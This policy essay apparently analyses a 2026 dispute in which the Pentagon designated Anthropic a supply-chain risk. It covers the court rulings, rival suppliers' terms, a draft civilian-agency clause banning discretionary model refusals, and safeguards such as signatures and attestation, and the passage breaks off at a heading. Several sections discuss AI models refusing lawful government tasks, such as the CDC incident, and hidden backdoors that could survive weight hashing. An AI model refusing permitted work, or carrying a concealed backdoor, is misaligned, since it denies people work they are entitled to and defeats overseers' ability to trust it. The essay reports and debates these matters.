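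Agencies obeyed within days. The Treasury and the health department cut off Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the possible consequences of staying. The company estimated that the measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### The Pentagon's operational case

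Michael set out the official reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after the announcements. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He said the risk had grown during the negotiations because Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operations, and become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

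The strongest version of this argument doesn't assume that Anthropic is hostile. Commanders need to plan with equipment that will work as it did in training. A model that refuses one step of a plan could endanger people relying on that step, and so could a supplier that starts a contract dispute during an operation. Contract limits matter even if the supplier can't enforce them technically, because a contractor that ignored them might lose access to the next model. Thayer, who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, writes that operational uncertainty arises whenever an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

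Michael's most concrete evidence was his account of an Anthropic executive questioning a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. He said this made the Pentagon seriously doubt whether Anthropic would keep Claude running. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic put news articles about the episode into the court record. Those articles name the contractor as Palantir, a data analysis company, and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January.

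What the executive asked is still in dispute. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. The district court found that the government's record didn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the job, objected on moral or legal grounds, or had some other concern. Michael did not identify anything that Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to it. The question can't have started the quarrel, because the Pentagon had asked the previous autumn for all the restrictions to be removed. But officials feared that a supplier with limits would start asking what its product was being used for, so it is understandable that they were alarmed when Anthropic apparently did.

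Michael's technical claims were weaker. He warned that Claude could "drift", or get worse, as Anthropic fed it new data. But an installed model does not change on its own, and Anthropic can't access it. The Pentagon also seemed less alarmed than the memo implied. On 4 March, two days after writing the memo, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The NSA began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, according to news reports cited in the court's order.

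### Two laws, two definitions

In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) points out that Hegseth made two designations under separate laws. Both laws let him exclude a supplier if he finds that this is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The laws define the risk differently, and Congress assigned challenges under each law to a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
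|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The Defense Secretary | The head of any agency it covers |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do to a system | sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | the same first two, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Where a supplier can challenge it | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington |
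| Result for Anthropic | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

Lawfare traces the first law to an incident in which a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into the Pentagon's classified networks. The second law is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

Anthropic went to both courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. On 8 April, the Washington court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints the order, in which the judges said Anthropic's refusal had prompted Hegseth's decision. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage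 how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict.

### The California ruling

By the time Lin heard the case, the government had retreated from much of what Trump and Hegseth had announced. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told her that the designation did not stop military contractors from using Claude for their other work. They could even use Claude under an ordinary licence to write software for a national security system. If the Pentagon objected, it could tell its contractors separately. The government had also backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access its installed models. It conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

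On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for speaking publicly, pointing to the timing and to officials' words. Michael's memo cited Anthropic's statements to the press as a reason for distrust, and Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". She also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, and that the company did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon's instructions from 2012 described that risk as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The law did not let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company, and the record didn't show what less intrusive measures he had considered.

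One government filing is important evidence of the designation's purpose. In it, the Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance, whatever rights the Pentagon had under its contract. Lin took this as an admission that signing on 27 February would not have spared Anthropic punishment. That is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's ultimatum, which had offered to spare Anthropic if it signed.

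### How the appeals court read "manipulate" and "deny"

A month later the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the court's opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, but thought the 2018 law covered Anthropic's conduct even if the company meant well. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the dictionary meanings they relied on. (CCIA is a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court.) Their reasoning went roughly like this:

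1. The 2018 law covers "any person", so an American company with no foreign ties can pose a supply-chain risk.
2. To "manipulate" a product is to skilfully arrange, operate or control it.
3. To "deny" a function is to decline to grant or allow it.
4. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these stop the model from doing some of the things that users ask. It therefore manipulates the product's design so as to deny some of its functions.
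5. Its reasons don't matter, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic answered that it had no back door into installed models and no remote "kill switch". The judges focused more on what it could do before delivery. Michael had cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", and every new version of Claude comes with whatever restrictions Anthropic has trained into it. The Pentagon could keep an old copy that no one can change, but the judges said it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

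This argument is stronger than the one about the kill switch. Models improve so quickly that a military that refused updates would soon fall behind, so the Pentagon does depend on its supplier's future choices. Its own tests might also miss a hidden change. But the same is true of every supplier, as the government had conceded in California.

The evidence that Claude's restrictions had got in the way was thinner. Katsas wrote that they had stopped the model from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". Lin's order describes one incident, the CDC's trouble with the commercial version, which Anthropic had helped to fix. The two limits in dispute were only contract terms. The opinion connects them to the model's performance on the ground that the quarrel over the overseas operation left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. That is a reasonable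 worry, but it depends on the disputed question to the contractor.

The judges deferred to Hegseth on whether a milder measure would have worked. He could have examined each contractor's use of Claude, they wrote, but he was entitled to make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense. They held that even if skipping advance notice was an error, it did no harm, since Anthropic received the supporting documents on 19 March, responded, and lost its request for reconsideration on 3 June.

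They also rejected the free speech claim, concluding that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for campaigning publicly for AI regulation. This conclusion directly contradicts Lin's view of the motive and confirms that the designation worked as a penalty for refusing a term. If the refusal was the reason, other suppliers can avoid designation by agreeing, which gives the Pentagon a strong means of removing usage policies. If the Pentagon feared secret tampering, as it said in California, agreeing would not have helped, and the designation looks more like an ordinary security measure that it applied to only one of several similar companies.

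### Henderson's reply

At the hearing in May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach, Bloomberg Government reports. In her dissent, she interpreted "manipulate" by looking at the words around it. Judges often assume that a general term at the end of a list covers things similar to the specific ones before it. Because this list begins with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", Henderson took "manipulate", the last item, to mean subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic, by contrast, had written its limits into a contract, told the Pentagon about them and openly refused to drop them. She concluded that Congress had not aimed the law at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

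She also wrote that the next supplier would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. She said that, under the majority's reading, a contractor that can and will enforce such restrictions presents a certainty of manipulation rather than just a risk.

The majority has a decent argument from the text. Congress had the older law in front of it when it wrote the new one, and it replaced "an adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate". It also put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, which suggests it knew how to require a bad motive when it wanted one. But reading "manipulate" broadly makes most of the list pointless, because if any control over a product's design is enough, Congress had no need to mention sabotage. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) adds that legislators' recorded statements about the threats they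 had in mind weigh against the dictionary definition the court used.

I find Henderson's reading more convincing, mainly because the majority's definition of a supply-chain risk covers so many companies. Every AI developer shapes its model's behaviour, and nearly all train their models to decline some requests, so they all meet the definition. Whether a company is excluded then depends only on an official's judgement that exclusion is necessary, which courts review very deferentially.

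On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's claim that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample. The petition was still undecided when Morse wrote on 20 November, and no decision has been reported since. For now Anthropic remains excluded from Pentagon systems under the 2018 law, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider boycott.

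### What the other suppliers accepted

The Pentagon could turn to other developers, and OpenAI announced an agreement with it within hours of the break with Anthropic. The developers' terms are hard to compare because nobody has published a complete contract. OpenAI has publicly described its agreement, but information about Google's and xAI's terms comes mainly from press reports.

| Supplier | Reported terms | Layer affected | Source |
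|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused to drop two limits | Usage policy, which it kept at the cost of the contract | Court records |
| OpenAI | Accepts lawful military use but says it keeps full discretion over its safety mechanisms | Usage policy; filters and trained refusals stay with OpenAI | OpenAI's own account |
| Google | Agreed to adjust safety settings and filters at the government's request; has no veto over lawful operations | Usage policy and filters | Press reports only |
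| xAI | Accepted the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms | Usage policy; effect on the other layers unknown | Press reports |

If the reports are right, Google agreed to more than the Pentagon had openly demanded of Anthropic. The February ultimatum concerned only contract terms, while Google reportedly promised to adjust its filters on request, which would let the Pentagon have technical safeguards changed repeatedly without renegotiating. How much this matters depends on which filters the promise covers. Turning off a filter that blocks harmless questions about explosives would help a bomb disposal team. The promise might also cover a filter that catches attempts to track a particular person, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

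OpenAI gave up some say over which uses the contract allows, but says it can still build a model that refuses. Refusals by the model might protect people better than Anthropic's limits did, since a contract term can't stop anyone from typing a prompt. That depends on OpenAI being willing to use its discretion against an important customer. In an internal message later published by The Information, written the day the Pentagon announced the break, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" OpenAI had agreed with the Pentagon as "safety theater". He was angry and writing about a rival, so this isn't strong evidence, but outsiders can't check OpenAI's assurance either.

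Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was clearer about the limits of the company's role. At a staff meeting in early March, he told employees that they might approve of a strike on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, but "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to a partial transcript that CNBC obtained and Techdirt quoted. His position is consistent with keeping technical safeguards, since a company can decide that its model is too unreliable for a task without judging a particular war.

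Yet the appeals court treated Anthropic's discretion over its model as a risk, and OpenAI has the same discretion. OpenAI can also change its guardrails and weights in each new version. Under the majority's definition, it too "manipulates" its product, and a refusal would "deny" a function. The obvious difference is that OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon. This supports Henderson's warning and means OpenAI's discretion may last only until it refuses something the Pentagon badly wants.

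### The draft clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates standard contracts that other federal agencies can buy through, took the idea beyond the military. It suspended Anthropic's models on its own AI platform on 27 February 2026, and in March it published a draft clause for AI purchases. Under the draft, a model could not refuse a request on the basis of its supplier's "discretionary policies", but the supplier would not have to retrain the model. The government could test the product for compliance without disclosing its test methods.

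Agencies have a fair reason to want something like this. A benefits office that buys a model to sort applications should not be restricted in using it because the supplier disapproves of the programme. A model can also obstruct official work by accident, as the CDC found.

Most safeguards are discretionary because few laws require a chatbot to refuse anything. A refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent could therefore count as the developer's own policy, just as much as a refusal to write a campaign speech. An agency could grant exceptions, but under the clause the supplier would have to ask for them.

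The clause bans refusals but doesn't require the supplier to retrain its model, and it is also unclear how these two terms fit together. The supplier would clearly have to waive any conflicting usage policy and turn off any filter it could. Refusals trained into the model's weights are less clear. The clause might let the supplier leave them in place, in which case it would have little effect on them. Or it might bar the supplier from selling a model that refuses, even though the supplier needn't retrain it. The supplier would then have to offer a different version or lose the sale, which would put pressure on a company that depends on federal business to retrain even without an order.

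The undisclosed tests would make this worse, because a supplier that failed might not know which refusals had counted against it and would have an incentive to remove more restrictions than the clause required. Many companies that sell to the government build their products on another developer's model. They would be promising how the model behaves without being able to change its weights, so they would probably press the developer to remove restrictions.

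GSA invited comments on the draft and does not appear to have adopted a final version. Until it does, the clause binds nobody, but it shows developers what the government may ask for. A narrower clause could give agencies most of what they need. It could require suppliers to list the kinds of request their models refuse and to fix, within a set time, any refusal that blocks an agency's lawful work, much as Anthropic did for the CDC. There would then be a record of which safeguards an agency had asked to remove.

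### Publicity, authority and review

Hegseth's January instruction does fairly well on the three tests. He published it, and a department can normally choose the terms on which it buys. Congress can overrule him by law, and a supplier that dislikes the terms can refuse them, provided it loses only the contract by doing so.

That last condition was not met on 27 February. Both announcements were public, but neither cited any legal authority, and Lin found that Hegseth's ban on commerce with Anthropic had none. It is harder to say whether the formal designation under the 2018 law met the condition. Anthropic did not see the supporting documents until ten days after it sued, and whether the law authorised the designation depends on what "manipulate" means. Three judges reviewed the designation, but it stayed in force for more than six months while they did so, and the majority then accepted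 most of Hegseth's judgements about security. Their ruling makes designation much more useful to future officials, who won't have to show that a supplier meant any harm.

Agreements made without a dispute are harder to defend because they get less publicity and review. The government has the authority to make them, but the public knows about Google's reported promise on filters only because someone talked to a journalist. A court is unlikely to examine a term that both sides accept, and the people a filter might have protected would struggle to sue over a contract they haven't seen. Anthropic's refusal put the Pentagon's demands, emails and reasons on the public record. When a company agrees quietly, voters have only its own description of the agreement, if it gives one. The Pentagon could publish a list of the safeguards it is allowed to switch off, and doing so wouldn't reveal any operation.

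## What happens when an agency goes around the company?

When a company refuses an agency, the agency can sometimes get what it wants without the company's help. Encryption protects a message only between certain points, so agencies learned to collect data outside those points. With AI, the equivalent is to switch to another model, or to another seller of the same model.

### Getting data where it isn't encrypted

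Popular messaging apps use end-to-end encryption, in which users' devices create and keep the keys. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company running the service handles only scrambled text, so it can't hand over readable messages. But the messages are readable on the sender's and recipient's phones, so an agency that hacks either phone can copy them.

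Agencies also collect data that encryption doesn't protect. For years Apple held the keys to most iCloud backups, so police with a warrant could get copies of messages that had been encrypted in transit. Encrypting a message also doesn't hide who sent it to whom. In June 2013 the *Guardian* published a secret court order that required the phone company Verizon to give the NSA daily records of all its customers' calls. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what was said. Congress ended this bulk collection in 2015.

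In October 2013 the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had tapped the private cables between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad. Google encrypted users' connections to its servers but copied data between its data centres unencrypted. The operation, called MUSCULAR, sent about 181 million records to NSA headquarters in one 30-day period. The NSA could already get data on particular accounts from both companies through PRISM, under court supervision, but the taps needed neither the companies' help nor a judge's approval. By spring 2014 both companies were encrypting the links.

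### Keeping or disclosing a flaw

Hacking a phone usually requires a flaw in its software. Agencies find flaws themselves or buy them. According to budget documents leaked in 2013, the NSA set aside $25.1 million that year for covert purchases. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. An agency that reports one to the maker protects everybody who uses the software, but soon can't use the flaw itself.

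The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017:

1. An agency that learns of an unknown flaw submits it to the NSA, which runs the process and notifies the other agencies.
2. Each agency says whether it has an interest in the flaw and whether it wants to disclose or keep it.
3. A board from ten departments and agencies, including Commerce and the CIA, weighs how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it is for spying or police work.
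4. If the board can't agree, it votes, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
5. The government tells the manufacturer about a flaw it decides to disclose, and reconsiders the ones it keeps every year.

The process is executive policy, so a president can change it without Congress. It also has a large gap, because an agency can buy the use of a hacking tool under terms that keep the flaw the tool exploits secret. The FBI never submitted the flaw behind the San Bernardino iPhone tool, saying it had not bought the technical details.

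The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its review, but it didn't say how long it had used them before disclosing them. A later report to Congress listed 39 disclosures for 2023, including ten flaws that the review board had considered in earlier years. The number of flaws withheld is still secret, so nobody outside the government can calculate the share disclosed.

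### Is hacking better than a backdoor?

Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze, Sandy Clark and Susan Landau made the best-known case for police hacking in 2014. They argued that software will have flaws whatever the police do, so hacking a suspect's device under a warrant exploits an existing weakness, while a backdoor adds one to everyone's device. Hacking also takes work for each target, which discourages mass surveillance. They wanted police to report flaws to manufacturers at once, and expected hacking tools to stay useful for a while because people are slow to install updates.

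Agencies often keep flaws for much longer than that. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, through a tool known as EternalBlue. It told Microsoft about the flaw only after somebody had stolen the tool. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May North Korean hackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. English hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The NSA doesn't deserve all the blame, because the victims had not installed a fix that was two months old, but an earlier warning would have given them years to install one.

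The danger of keeping a flaw also depends on how often somebody else finds it. RAND researchers studied about 200 zero-days in 2017 and estimated that outsiders discover 5.7 percent of a stockpile each year. A Harvard team studying a different set of flaws estimated 15 to 20 percent. At constant rates, the chance of somebody else finding a flaw within five years would be 25 percent on RAND's estimate and 56 to 67 percent on Harvard's. An agency can defend keeping a flaw for a few months on either estimate, but five years is hard to defend on Harvard's.

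Warrants don't always keep hacking narrow. In 2015 the FBI took over a website for sharing child abuse images and used a single warrant to hack more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries. Prosecutors later dropped at least one case because they would not show the defence how the hacking tool worked.

The trade in spyware does wider damage. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sold its Pegasus phone-hacking software to governments for use against criminals and terrorists, but several used it against journalists and opposition politicians. The United States put NSO on an export blacklist in 2021. Every government that buys such tools helps fund the search for new flaws, which the sellers have no reason to report.

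I think targeted hacking is still less harmful than a legally required backdoor, because a manufacturer can fix a flaw once it knows about it but would have to keep the backdoor. That depends on each warrant limiting whom the police may hack, and on the manufacturer learning of the flaw after months rather than years.

### Four substitutes for a restricted model

An agency that can't use one developer's model as it likes has four main alternatives:

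| Substitute | Company limits that may remain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A rival developer's model | The rival's contract, filters and trained refusals | The rival may be less capable, or may refuse too |
| The same model through a contractor or cloud reseller | Trained refusals, and the usage policy if the seller passes it on | The developer may find out and object |
| An open-weight model | A licence that is hard to enforce, and refusals that the agency can train away | Weaker performance, and the staff and hardware to run it |
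| A model the agency trains itself | None | Enormous cost and a shortage of experts |

The government gets much of its AI through contractors and resellers. Claude reached the Pentagon's classified systems through Palantir. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Claude as deeply integrated into the Maven Smart System, which gives troops a combined picture of incoming intelligence. Palantir helped to build Maven, which runs on Amazon's cloud. A developer in that position depends on its partners to pass on its terms and to tell it about violations. Part of this route remains open even under the Pentagon's ban, since contractors may still use Claude under an ordinary licence.

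With open-weight models, an agency can bypass the developer altogether. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control once they publish the weights. In 2024, Reuters found that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama for military intelligence work, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. Meta called this unauthorised, but it couldn't take back the copy. Days later it announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

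The Pentagon now wants open models as well. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". In an interview that day, the Pentagon's Emil Michael described open source as a new effort there and said he wanted "multiple different paths", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). TechSpot interprets the choice of Nvidia and Reflection, a start-up that builds open-weight models, as part of that effort. The Pentagon did not say in its announcement which open models the military would run or what it would use them for.

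Training a model from scratch is the least likely substitute in the near term. Gomes cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power for AI, but private companies own most of it. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) still want the government to rebuild its own expertise, starting with the data systems that military AI depends on. They note that taxpayers funded the Maven system, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. They see public capacity as a way to restore democratic control over military AI. It would also remove companies' ability to refuse, so any limits would have to come from Congress, the courts or the military's own rules.

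### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

In February 2026 the Pentagon could not easily replace Claude, the only leading model on its classified networks. An official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) conceded that rivals "are just behind" in specialised government uses. In March the head of one government contractor estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. According to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven. Some staff were delaying the change in the hope of a settlement, the article reported, and others had gone back to searching data by hand in Excel.

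The switch went faster than that estimate. On 10 September, a little over six months after the break, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, that Maven had moved months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*).

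Michael and Sankar both had reason to say that all was well, since Michael led the fight with Anthropic and Sankar's company sells Maven. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, though the reports they cite about trouble removing Claude are from March. So it is fairly well established that the Pentagon moved to replacements, but how good they are is still uncertain.

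Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. In March, an IT contractor had called Claude the best and complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers. The models had changed between the two accounts, and neither account is a controlled test. Another official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. But he blamed the government platform, where he couldn't build agents or connect the model to his email, so his comparison is weak evidence about the models.

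The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly used Mythos despite the designation. This is the best evidence that Anthropic still had something its rivals lacked. A substitute can be good enough for summarising intelligence but fall well short in hacking.

### How much is one refusal worth?

Rozenshtein's prediction that the government would find unconstrained AI elsewhere was largely right. A refusal can still delay an agency or leave it with a worse tool. Suppose switching takes six months and the best permissive model is four months behind the restricted one. The agency cannot do some of its work for six months, then uses a model about as good as the restricted one was four months earlier. The four-month gap lasts only as long as the refusing company keeps its lead.

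For some tasks, it hardly matters that permissive models lag behind the best ones. Combining location records with browsing histories to profile millions of people may need only a competent model, and an agency might tolerate mistakes that would be disastrous for the people it wrongly flagged. Once a permissive model can do the job, a better model's refusal doesn't protect anyone, because the agency can use the permissive one instead.

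If the military used a model even less reliable than Claude for autonomous weapons, Anthropic's refusal would have kept the company out of that work but put more people at risk. This is a serious argument for staying involved, but a supplier that will accept any use in order to stay has little influence left. Whether refusing does more good than harm depends on whether the military would field the worse model, which its own testers might prevent.

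Rival companies have rarely kept the same limits for long. Google let its contract for Project Maven, the forerunner of the current system, lapse after about 4,000 employees signed a petition in 2018. Palantir took over the work, which has since grown into a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. This April, more than 600 employees urged Google to reject classified work, but it signed a classified deal anyway. When OpenAI agreed to replace Claude, it sought similar protections on surveillance and weapons but later had to amend the agreement. Sam Altman admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Michigan Public, 2026, *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

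If all the leading developers refused together, an agency would have only open-weight models or its own, and the gap would probably be wider. But a joint refusal is the hardest kind of refusal to reconcile with the view that elected governments should decide, because a few companies would be denying the military a technology that nobody else could supply. It might also break competition law.

Refusing also gets less effective each time. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any developer can fall behind. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that having several suppliers was "necessary and, frankly, inevitable". Having several suppliers does make sense for the military, but the next developer to refuse will face a customer that already has certified alternatives, so the switch may take days instead of months.

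### What would settle it

Nobody outside the government can yet say how much Anthropic's refusal held the Pentagon back. To find out, an inspector general or a congressional committee would need to measure four things:

- **The capability gap.** Testers would give Claude and its replacements the same military tasks and score the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They would need separate results for surveillance and targeting, because an average could hide a large gap in either.
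- **The cost of switching.** For each system, they would record when Claude stopped, when the replacement matched its earlier performance, and how much money and staff time this took.
- **Rivals' limits.** They would compare the full contracts and test which requests each installed model still refuses.
- **Actual use.** They would check whether the military went on to do, with another model, either of the two things Anthropic had refused to allow.

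The Pentagon already has some of this information from its own tests of each new model. If the replacements performed equally well within weeks and the military used them for the disputed purposes, Anthropic's refusal achieved little in practice. If the replacements remained much worse at those tasks for a long time, the refusal held the Pentagon back. If the military never attempted the disputed uses with any model, investigators would also need its internal plans to tell whether the refusal stopped it or whether it had not intended those uses, as officials said during the dispute.

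## What can AI developers prepare in advance?

In February 2026 Anthropic had three days to respond to Hegseth's ultimatum, and in June it had to act on the Commerce Department's letter the same evening. A developer can't build much of a defence in that time. Encryption companies have had about thirty years to work out how to prepare, and AI developers can copy much of what they do, although the most effective method is the least suited to AI developers.

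### Being unable to comply

In September 2014 Apple changed the iPhone so that the key protecting its data depended on the user's passcode, which Apple never learns. Until then Apple had extracted data from locked phones for the police, and it now told them it no longer could. Signal, a messaging service, keeps almost no records, so when an American grand jury demanded a user's data in 2016, it could supply only the dates the user had signed up and last connected.

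Lavabit, an email company, had not prepared in this way. In 2013 the FBI wanted data about one customer, and a court ordered the company to hand over the key that protected every customer's connection. The owner, Ladar Levison, eventually gave the FBI the key and closed the service.

Giving up the ability to comply works best against legal orders for data. An AI developer can do this by deleting conversations quickly, but it then can't investigate customers who use the model for fraud or hacking. The developer can't give up its power over the model's behaviour, because it can always retrain the model.

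Developers can at least avoid storing an unrestricted model. They often make a "helpful-only" version, which refuses almost nothing, so that testers can measure what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. The Defense Production Act arguably gives officials a stronger basis for demanding this existing version than for ordering a developer to build something new. Deleting the helpful-only version after each round of tests would improve the developer's legal position, but it would barely slow down anyone who can retrain the model, and the developer would have to make the version again for the next round.

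A state can also order a company to regain an ability it gave up, as the FBI tried to do in San Bernardino, or make the company withdraw the protection, as Britain in effect did with Apple's encrypted backup.

### Publishing what governments ask for

Google began publishing counts of government requests for data in 2010, and most large internet companies followed. An AI developer could also publish a register of the changes it has made to its models for governments, listing the agency, the product, the layer of safeguards and the date. This would help most against quiet purchasing deals, and against requests like the one that led Juniper to put Dual EC into its firewalls. A register takes little work to keep, but some agencies will prefer a supplier that doesn't have one. The developer could therefore limit an entry to the fact that a national security customer had asked for a chemistry filter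 to be off.

The register can't include orders that the company must keep secret. Some companies therefore publish a statement, known as a warrant canary, that they have never received such an order, and remove it if they receive one. In November 2013 Apple stated that it had never received an order under the law behind the bulk collection of phone records. By September 2014 its reports no longer included the statement. Some readers concluded that Apple had received an order, but the Justice Department had also changed the rules on what companies could report, and outsiders couldn't tell which explained the removal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation helped run a website that tracked canaries and closed it in 2016, partly because changes to canaries were hard to interpret. By then Australia had made it an offence to reveal even that a certain kind of warrant does not exist.

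A warrant canary for AI should be narrow enough that users can learn something from its removal. For example, a developer could state every month that no government has required it to change the weights or filters of its public model. If the statement stopped appearing, users would know within about a month that there was a problem, but not what it was. American courts haven't decided whether the government can make a company keep publishing a canary that has become false.

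### Requiring several signatures

Clipper's designers split each chip's key between two agents so that neither could misuse it alone. The internet's address system keeps its master key in locked hardware and similarly requires at least three of seven trusted volunteers to take part before anyone can use the key.

An AI developer could require several people to approve any change to its training data, filters, system prompts or weights. xAI tightened its review process after the "white genocide" episode. Suppose each of five employees has a 5 percent chance of secretly working for someone else. If any of them can make a change alone, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one corrupt employee could do so. If three of them must approve each change, the chance that enough of them are corrupt falls to about 0.1 percent.

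The calculation assumes that the five act independently, so it fits bribed employees and intruders much better than it fits a decision by the company. If the chief executive makes a secret deal, all five may sign because their boss asked them to. Juniper's engineers could all have approved Dual EC in good faith. The signers therefore need to know who requested a change and why, and at least one of them, perhaps a board member, should not depend on the chief executive for a job.

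Collecting signatures also takes time. Anthropic needed a new filter quickly in June 2026, and a developer under attack may need one within hours. The developer could let one signatory make an emergency change that expires after two days unless the others approve it.

### Fingerprints and hardware proof

A developer can publish a cryptographic hash of a model's weights to serve as the model's fingerprint. Changing even one weight produces a completely different hash, so anyone who holds a copy of the model can check whether it is the standard version.

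Users of a hosted model don't hold the weights, so they need proof from the server, a technique called remote attestation:

1. When the server starts, a protected part of its processor hashes the software and weights that it loads.
2. The processor signs the hash with a private key that the manufacturer built into it.
3. The user's device checks the signature and looks for the hash in a public log, to which the developer can add entries but from which it can't quietly remove any.
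4. If the hash is missing, the device sends nothing.

Apple built a system much like this for its own AI service in 2024. Browsers use similar logs to check the certificates that identify websites. Browser makers adopted the logs after somebody broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate company, in 2011 and used false certificates to spy on Gmail users in Iran. An attacker can still obtain a false certificate, but a browser that requires logging will reject it unless it has been recorded in a public log.

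A public log of software releases would be a good defence against a secret change aimed at one user. If iPhones had accepted only publicly logged software in 2016, Apple could not have installed the FBI's special version without creating an entry that anyone could see.

But a hash can only show whether a model has changed. If someone had planted a backdoor during training, the compromised model would still match its published hash, just as Crypto AG could have published accurate fingerprints of its rigged machines. Attestation also depends on the chip's security. In October 2025 researchers showed that a person with physical access to certain Intel servers could extract the signing keys with equipment costing less than $1,000 and fake the proof. An agency that runs a model in its own building has that access. Attestation can therefore protect the public's version much better than it can help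 a developer track what is happening to a classified copy. The hardware and engineering are also expensive for a small company.

### Outside evaluators

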